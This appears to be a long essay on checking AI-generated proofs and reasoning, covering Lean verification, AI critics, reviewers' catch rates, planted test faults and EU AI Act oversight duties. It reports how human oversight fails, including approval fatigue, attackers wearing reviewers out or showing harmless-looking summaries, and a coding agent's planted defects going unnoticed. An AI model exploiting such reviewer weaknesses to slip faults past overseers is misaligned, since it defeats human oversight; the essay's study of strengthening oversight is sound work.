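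OpenAI's October 2026 release contained full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Readers again had to check that the formal statements matched the original problems. Nobody had yet confirmed this when *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

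The Riemann proof was much easier to accept because its statement was in Mathlib before Alpöge began, so neither he nor Claude could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. *Prove2Me*, a platform for formalising mathematics, applies the same principle. For each project, people review the goal, the definitions and a few milestones, and AI agents fill in everything between them.

A single researcher can divide the work in a similar way. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. The human author chose the questions, read the full main text, reviewed the appendix proofs, and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. This was still a lot of reading, but a mistake in an intermediate step could no longer make a machine-checked theorem false.

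### Twenty times longer

People may still want to understand a machine-checked proof or build on it. A December 2026 paper measures one obstacle to this, which it calls *compression debt*. The debt is higher when a proof spells everything out instead of dividing the argument into named lemmas, smaller results that later proofs can reuse.

Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026) is an AI-written summary of a paper that compares 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and with 156,127 theorems in Mathlib. It reports that, for statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about twenty times as long as the human ones and had far more compression debt. These figures are less certain than if they came directly from the paper.

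Both people and agents were less likely to build on theorems with a high debt. When the researchers adjusted for length, the agents built on theorems with about the same debt as people did. So the agents seem to prefer using the same kind of mathematics as people do, but produce work that neither they nor people would readily use. Review and maintenance shorten human proofs by only a few per cent over several years, which would barely reduce a twentyfold difference.

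A formal proof is nearly always longer than its version on paper, but that can't explain the gap here because both sets of proofs are written in Lean. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, calls the ratio of formal length to paper length the *de Bruijn factor*.

*Lean Census* (2026) also found that AI-generated proofs are longer and that more of their text is in pieces used only once. One-off proofs written by people in the Mathlib community have much the same structure, so a difference in purpose might explain some of this. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true has little reason to tidy up the lemmas.

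AI doesn't have to write such long proofs. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), more than a third of the proofs found by the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than Mathlib's. A more recent system for simplifying proofs cuts the length of proofs of competition problems by more than half. A proof that is twenty times too long would still be ten times too long after being halved, but developers have only begun to work on this.

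Named lemmas should also reduce the load on a human reader, because someone who already knows a lemma can treat it as one step instead of following its proof line by line. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) proposes measuring how understandable a proof is by its size, relative to a shared library of known results. He also suggests that a hard proof may have a clearer equivalent that the model didn't find. None of these studies tested human comprehension, though, and a short proof can be difficult because it leaves out steps that a reader needs.

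### Is certainty without understanding enough?

In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton now argue that a proof nobody can read doesn't function as a proof at all. A machine's verdict shows only whether the proof was verified, without the ideas that would help anyone solve another problem.

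Their warnings about wrong statements and faulty checkers are well founded, as Left to Solve and the summer's bugs show. But they go too far when they predict that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" for truly interesting theorems. On 20 November, two days after the date on their paper, Alpöge released a proof of one of the most interesting theorems in mathematics, and it passed formal checking.

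A single yes-or-no answer can also be very useful. Number theorists have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis is true. All of those results now hold without that assumption, and nobody had to read Alpöge's code to establish this.

Henry Cohn seems to make a better case for understanding in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He argues that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't just ask an expert. This applies well beyond mathematics. For example, a manager who doesn't understand how a forecast depends on its assumptions may ask an AI for the wrong forecast, and the AI may produce it without error.

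The Association for Human Mathematics adds an objection about responsibility in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It argues that no one can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that AI companies' way of producing proofs seems designed to excuse people from responsibility. It also says that no mathematician can be fully certain the proof is correct. That claim is hard to defend after the next day's checks, unless "fully" sets a standard that no long human proof would meet either. The objection about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim.

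Other mathematicians expect the explanation to follow. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains the new ideas. According to 科学网's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), the Fields medalist James Maynard was inclined to believe the proof but said that its ideas would take time to understand. Writing about OpenAI's October results in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that people would find all sorts of uses for the ideas if they understood them. He thinks this is a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave that to AI as well.

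In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. He adds that nobody should keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

With the help of AI models, Rubinstein had a 164-page guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The longer version reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. That is a lot of progress for two days, but the guide is written in ordinary mathematical prose, which a proof assistant's kernel can't check, so readers who rely on it need to look for mistakes themselves.

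An earlier result shows that a proof can come with an explanation. Claude raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeta zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic reports that Claude also wrote a formally verifiable proof, and that two of its mathematicians studied the work and wrote a concise note for experts.

Thirty-two mathematicians at a summit in October took a position between the two sides. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the libraries.

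Whether someone needs to understand a formal proof probably depends on what they intend to do with the result. If they only need to know that a statement is true, they can rely on the proof once they have read the statement and its definitions. But they need to understand the argument if they have to adapt it to a new case or explain to someone else why it holds.

### When there is no formal checker

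Organisations can't use Lean for most of the work they check, because nobody has a formal definition of, for example, a suitable treatment or a fair reading of a contract. They can instead use another AI model, often called a *critic*, to read the argument and point out possible faults. A critic writes its objections for a person to read, unlike the verifier in a prover-verifier game, which scores solutions during training.

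AI critics are fast. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Reading it once, at 400 words a page, would take more than 26 hours.

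In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes how he checks a promising argument from a model. He asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as settling the matter. This is one expert's habit, and he can judge the objections.

Earlier experiments with human readers found some benefit. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. When two human experts who had read the story argued for opposing answers, the judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when one expert argued for a single answer, which was correct half the time. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers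 but also invented some. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

More recent results with AI debaters are encouraging but limited. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after advice from one. Palod and colleagues' small test of arguments for and against each answer found a similar effect, but it could have been due to chance. Both results are for overall accuracy and don't separate hits from false alarms.

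Software can also mark doubtful steps in a trace, as the tool in *When the Chain Breaks* does, but that study's think-aloud sessions had no comparison group without the marks.

### Judging the critic as well

An AI critic's objections are further claims that the reader has to check. Anyone can quickly confirm an objection that half of 20 isn't 12. But if the objection is that a patient's kidney function rules out a certain dose, a reader who couldn't judge the original dose probably can't judge the objection either. Critics should therefore help most with errors that readers might miss but would recognise once pointed out.

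A critic's false objections add up over a long trace. Suppose it flags 80% of faulty steps and 5% of sound ones. In a trace of 100 steps with one fault, it flags about six steps on average, and about five of those are sound. At 30 seconds a step, the reader can redo the flagged steps in three minutes, whereas redoing all 100 would take 50 minutes.

The problem comes from the traces without faults. If one trace in ten contains a fault, the critic makes about 500 false objections for every eight correct ones. Suppose the reader judges these objections well, upholding 90% of the correct ones and only 10% of the false ones, and rejects a trace after upholding any objection to it. The table assumes that the critic's errors on different steps are independent, and that the reader's are too.

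| | Critic flags 5% of sound steps | Critic flags 1% of sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| False objections per sound trace | 5 | 1 |
| Faulty steps that the critic flags and the reader confirms | 72% | 72% |
| Sound traces that the reader rejects | 39% | 10% |

The 72% is 80% of 90%, so the pair find a smaller share of faults than either rate alone. The 39% is the chance that the reader upholds at least one false objection in 100 sound steps, if the chance is 0.5% for each step (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Even a small false alarm rate per step can therefore lead a critic to cause the rejection of a great deal of good work.

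Readers may also ignore all of the critic's objections if many are false, as physicians do when they get too many warnings. Or they may trust the critic too much and assume that a trace without flags is sound. In this example, the critic misses one fault in five, and a reader who checks only the flagged steps will miss those faults too.

A second critic helps only to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. If two critics each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%, but if they always miss the same faults, both will miss the full 20%. In Idrissi's experience, models' errors aren't independent, so he still reads the argument himself. A team can measure the overlap by planting known errors in some solutions and counting how many both critics miss.

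## Turning readers' performance into an oversight arrangement

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 AI explanations a month, of which 5% are faulty. In a test, its readers caught 66% of faulty explanations and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones. For short solutions in plain text, Zhou and colleagues found a similar catch rate, and Lim and colleagues found a similar rate of wrong flags.

Of the 50 faulty explanations, the readers catch 33 and miss 17. They also flag 95 of the 950 sound ones. About a quarter of the 128 flagged explanations are faulty (33 ÷ 128), as are about 2% of the 872 accepted ones (17 ÷ 872).

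About 2% of the explanations that readers approve are therefore faulty, compared with 5% before review. That may be good enough for product descriptions but not for drug doses. People who rely on the approval can't judge this from a "reviewed" label, so the organisation should give them the figure. It should also have flagged explanations checked again, because rejecting them all would discard 95 good explanations to stop 33 bad ones.

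Reading 1,000 short solutions at a minute each takes about 17 hours, while reading 1,000 long traces at an hour each takes 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks.

### Adding a second reader

To catch more of the 50 faults, two people could read everything and flag whatever either of them doubts. If their misses are independent, both will miss 11.6% of faults (0.34 × 0.34), or about 6, compared with 17 for one reader. False alarms would nearly double, to 181.

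Misses are rarely fully independent, because some faults are harder to see than others. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) measured this in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* by asking people to find a T among many Ls and showing them the same displays twice. The researchers placed the number of double misses on a scale from 0, where a second miss is pure chance, to 1, where people miss the same targets both times. The averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, depending on the display.

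The same scale gives the share of the second reader's benefit that is lost. If the two readers' misses are independent, the second reader catches 11 faults that the first reader missed. At 0.30, that number falls by three-tenths, to about 8. At 1, the second reader catches none of them.

The experiment compared each person with themselves, and letters are much simpler than arguments, so 0.30 is only a starting point. Two readers' misses could overlap more when they check reasoning, if both lack the same knowledge. For example, two clerks who don't know that a drug harms people with kidney disease will both accept a dose chosen without considering that risk. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier work by Wolfe's group in which one searcher tended to miss what the other had missed.

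People may also try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who monitored an automated system with a partner, and expected only the team's results to count, each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than one person's. When they expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people on their own, and pairs again did better than one person. In the example, a 25% drop would cut each reader's catch rate from 66% to 49.5%. Two such readers with independent misses would catch 37 faults, only four more than one attentive reader.

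The rule for combining two verdicts also matters. According to Chen and Howe, two radiologists read each mammogram at a screening service in Victoria, Australia, and a third decides if they disagree. Alternatively, the second person could read only what the first flagged and make the final decision. The table assumes that every reader has the same rates, and that readers' false alarms overlap as much as their misses do.

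| Arrangement | Faults caught (of 50) | False alarms | Accepted items that are faulty | Hours for short solutions | Hours for long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 33 | 95 | 1.9% | 17 | 1,000 |
| Two readers, either can flag, no overlap | 44 | 181 | 0.7% | 33 | 2,000 |
| Two readers, either can flag, overlap of 0.30 | 41 | 155 | 1.1% | 33 | 2,000 |
| Two readers, either can flag, complete overlap | 33 | 95 | 1.9% | 33 | 2,000 |
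| Two readers, a third settles disagreements, no overlap | 37 | 27 | 1.4% | 37 | 2,193 |
| Second reader settles the first reader's flags, no overlap | 22 | 10 | 2.9% | 19 | 1,128 |

The last arrangement takes little work and removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through 11 faults that the first reader caught, because the second reader fails to recognise them. A second reader who can see the first one's reasons should do better. Even so, anyone who can dismiss flags should be better at the task than the person who raised them, or have more time.

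A second reader is also much less productive than the first. The first finds one fault for every 30 explanations read, while the second adds one for every 89 if misses are independent and one for every 127 at an overlap of 0.30. For long traces, each extra fault at that overlap takes 127 hours of work. An organisation may do better to spend those hours giving the first reader more time or better training.

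### Why real checking may go worse than the test

The rates of 66% and 10% come from a test, and tests usually contain many faults. Faults may be rare in real work, and people tend to miss rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first showed this in searches of images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

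*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer that nothing was there (a change in bias), but they were no worse at telling targets from other things (sensitivity). Smaller studies found larger effects, which suggests that researchers published striking results more readily, so the true effect is probably smaller than the average reported effect.

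Suppose the readers in the example were tested on a set in which half the explanations were faulty, and their bias then shifted half a standard deviation towards accepting explanations once only 5% were faulty. Wolfe's figures imply a shift about twice as large if sensitivity stays the same. The readers would now catch 23 faults instead of 33 and raise 36 false alarms instead of 95. The organisation might see the drop in false alarms as an improvement, although 2.8% of the accepted explanations would now be faulty.

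Each kind of fault is rarer still. If the 50 faults are split equally among ten kinds, each kind appears in only 0.5% of explanations. In a luggage-screening game described by the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

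Nobody seems to have tested this effect on people reading AI reasoning, and it may be weaker there. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after each image whether they had been right, because the feedback repeatedly showed them how rare targets were. People who check AI explanations seldom get feedback that quickly. In some categorization tasks, people without feedback even become more likely to say that a rare category is present.

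Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. If people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander, telling readers to be more suspicious will not help much, but shorter sessions might.

The largest recent test of attention over a session comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the command in one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

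The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and a command is far shorter than a reasoning trace. But a shorter text should be easier to check, which makes the low rate more worrying. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of such requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. A rejection may only reflect a difference in taste, but the contrast suggests that people examine a few substantial decisions more carefully than a long series of small ones.

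Anthropic compared the testers with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The post does not include how many safe commands the automated check would have blocked, which an organisation would also need to know to compare the two. Testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. If the two had missed commands independently, testers would have refused about 16, so they added less to the automated check than their overall refusal rate suggests.

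Trust is harder to measure than attention. People tend to check a reliable system's output less the longer they use it, which is called *automation bias*. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking its work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another had started checking again after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

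The researchers then watched 36 people use a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. People readily noticed a defect when it made a visible check fail. When no visible check failed, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A wrong answer at the end of a fluent explanation is like a defect that makes no visible check fail, since nothing on the page marks it as wrong.

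Records of real work suggest that people may read little of what AI writes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) written by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 59% had comments only from AI, 10% only from people, and 31% from both.

The 61% figure overstates how neglected AI-written code is, because projects differ in how much they review any code. In projects that received pull requests from both people and AI, at least one person commented on 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. The content of the comments differed more, with instructions to an AI agent making up 26% of people's comments on AI-written code and 2% on human-written code. The remaining comments include remarks as brief as "thanks", and someone may have read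 a change closely without commenting, so the number of reviews is a poor measure of how carefully people read the code.

### Deciding what people should read

If careful reading is scarce, the organisation has to decide where to use it. It can have people read every explanation, a random sample, or those that are more likely to be faulty or would do more harm if they were.

Suppose there is time to read 200 of the 1,000 explanations. A random 200 will contain about 10 faults. Now suppose that an AI critic, or a simple rule such as "every explanation that converts units", picks 200 that contain 30 of the 50 faults. With the original reading rates, the results are:

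| What one person reads | Faults caught (of 50) | False alarms | Accepted items that are faulty | Hours for short solutions | Hours for long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 33 | 95 | 1.9% | 17 | 1,000 |
| A random 200 | 7 | 19 | 4.5% | 3 | 200 |
| The selected 200 | 20 | 17 | 3.1% | 3 | 200 |

Reading everything catches the most faults as long as readers stay alert. If tiredness pushed their catch rate below 40%, they would catch fewer faults by reading all 1,000 than by reading the selected 200 attentively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and similarly finds that sending that person every action can be less safe than sending fewer. The paper did not test this on people, so the point at which more reading becomes harmful is unknown.

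Companies are moving in this direction. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argues that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers, and Perplexity and Anthropic name approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to approve each action. The document also cites Google DeepMind's warning that attackers could deliberately wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

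Choosing which outputs people review works only as well as the signal used to choose them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other needed 29.6%, presumably because the second gave better signs of when it was wrong. An organisation that chooses a model by accuracy alone could end up with a third more work to review.

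**High stakes** are a reason to read an explanation even when it is no more likely than others to contain a fault. Suppose a fault would cost £10,000 in each of 100 explanations and £100 in each of the other 900. At a fault rate of 5%, faults would cost £50,000 in the first group and £4,500 in the second. Reading the first 100 would prevent about £33,000 of losses, while reading the other 900 would prevent about £3,000. Important explanations should also come early in a session, before readers' attention drops.

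**Random samples** show whether the fault rate is changing, though they are a poor way to remove faults. Most of the readers' flags are false alarms, so an expert has to confirm them. The organisation then divides the number of confirmed faults by the readers' catch rate to estimate the total. At a catch rate of 66%, seven confirmed faults in 200 explanations suggest about 10.6 real ones (7 ÷ 0.66), or a fault rate of 5.3%. With so few faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If readers found no faults in the sample, the true rate could still be about 2%.

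The organisation can also use a sample to decide when to read more. For example, it could read all 1,000 explanations in any month when experts confirm at least 11 faults in the sample of 200. If the fault rate stayed at 5%, this would happen by chance in about 7% of months. If the rate doubled, it would happen in about three-quarters of them. When a critic or rule selects which explanations people read, the organisation also needs to check a random sample of the rest. Otherwise it will never find out about the 20 faults that the critic or rule missed.

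**Requiring short reasoning** reduces the time each reading takes. If 1,000 long traces take an hour each to read, replacing them with solutions that take a minute to check cuts the total from 1,000 hours to about 17. But a model made to write checkable solutions may be less accurate, as Kirchner and colleagues' was. If the fault rate rose from 5% to 7%, readers who catch 66% of faults would miss 24 of the 70 in the short solutions. They would miss only 17 of the 50 in the long traces if they caught the same share, but nobody has shown that they do. If they catch less than about 52% of the faults in long traces, they will miss more than 24, and the short solutions will be safer as well as much faster to check.

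Many organisations already check their AI agents' work at short intervals. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Most organisations would probably do best to use short solutions wherever the task allows, read all high-stakes items in full, and check a selection of the rest plus a small random sample of whatever remains. In the example, reading the 100 high-stakes explanations, 150 selected ones and 50 random ones would take five hours for short solutions and 300 hours for long traces.

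### Planting faults to keep readers honest and alert

All of these calculations depend on a catch rate that may change from month to month. To keep measuring it, the organisation can add explanations with known faults to the ordinary work. Airport scanners similarly sometimes insert a weapon into the image of a real bag, and screeners who miss too many have to retrain.

Such items may also help people find real faults. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a T among Ls. Each student searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, once without extra displays and once with 50 extra displays that gave feedback. The students found more of the real targets when the extra displays were included, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Several other remedies, including making people wait before they answer,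 had failed in earlier research.

In a further experiment, people searched for two different letters, and the benefit was greater for the letter that appeared more often among the test items. Planting arithmetic slips may therefore do little to help readers notice when the model has misread a question. The organisation should plant the kinds of fault that its current model makes, with extra examples of the rare and dangerous ones.

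Chen and Howe obtained less encouraging results when they compared test items with a second reader at about the same workload. In the version with test items, each image had only one first reader, but planted targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. When the targets were made to resemble tumours, people caught more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing improvement in sensitivity and did not recommend a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

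Raising the share of faults that far would also take a lot of time. In the example, it would require about 700 planted explanations, which would add 700 hours if they were long traces. Planting 50 would add only 50 hours for long traces, or 50 minutes for short solutions. This would raise the share of faulty items from 5% to 9.5%, which may be too little to change how people read, but 50 planted explanations are enough to estimate roughly what share of faults readers catch. If they catch 33 of the 50, their true catch rate is probably between 53% and 79%.

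Readers should know that the organisation plants faults in some explanations, even if they don't know which ones, and nobody should act on a planted explanation by mistake. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends using harmless but materially wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. It also lists other signs of whether approval is real: how long people take, how often they edit or reject something, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. Review time can show that someone approved an explanation without reading it, as when a reader approves a 7,500-word trace in 40 seconds.

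People can lose skill as well as attention. To counter this, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that they regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotating between assisted and unassisted work. The hours spent on this practice belong in the budget too, although it isn't a direct way to catch faults.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for *high-risk* AI systems, which include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and some areas of education. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

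- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The Act also requires a second reader for matches from remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces. At least two competent people must verify each match separately before an organisation acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

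The duty does not apply yet, because an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley says the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. Another copy of the text, *Article 14*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which deals with products already under EU safety law.

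Critics object that the Act relies on abilities that people may not have. Knowing about automation bias does not make a person immune to it, just as an instruction to look for errors barely changed how Panse and colleagues' participants read proofs. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the bias also comes from how a system is designed and where people use it. They argue that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce, and that the Act puts too much of the burden on the companies that provide systems and too little on the organisations that use them. A provider can warn about overreliance, but it cannot stop an employer from giving each reader 1,000 explanations a day.

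The best reply to the critics is that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and effectiveness can be tested. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Whether the critics are right will depend largely on which tests are used. The permission requests in Anthropic's study would do well on a checklist, since they showed people what the agent was about to do and let them refuse, but an experiment found that people stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

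A regulator could instead ask for the catch rate, the false alarm rate and the fault rate, measured on the organisation's own readers under ordinary working conditions. If those readers caught too few faults, the organisation would have to change the system, the workload or how it uses the output. Because it would have to show that its readers can catch enough faults, the duty would no longer assume an ability that people lack.
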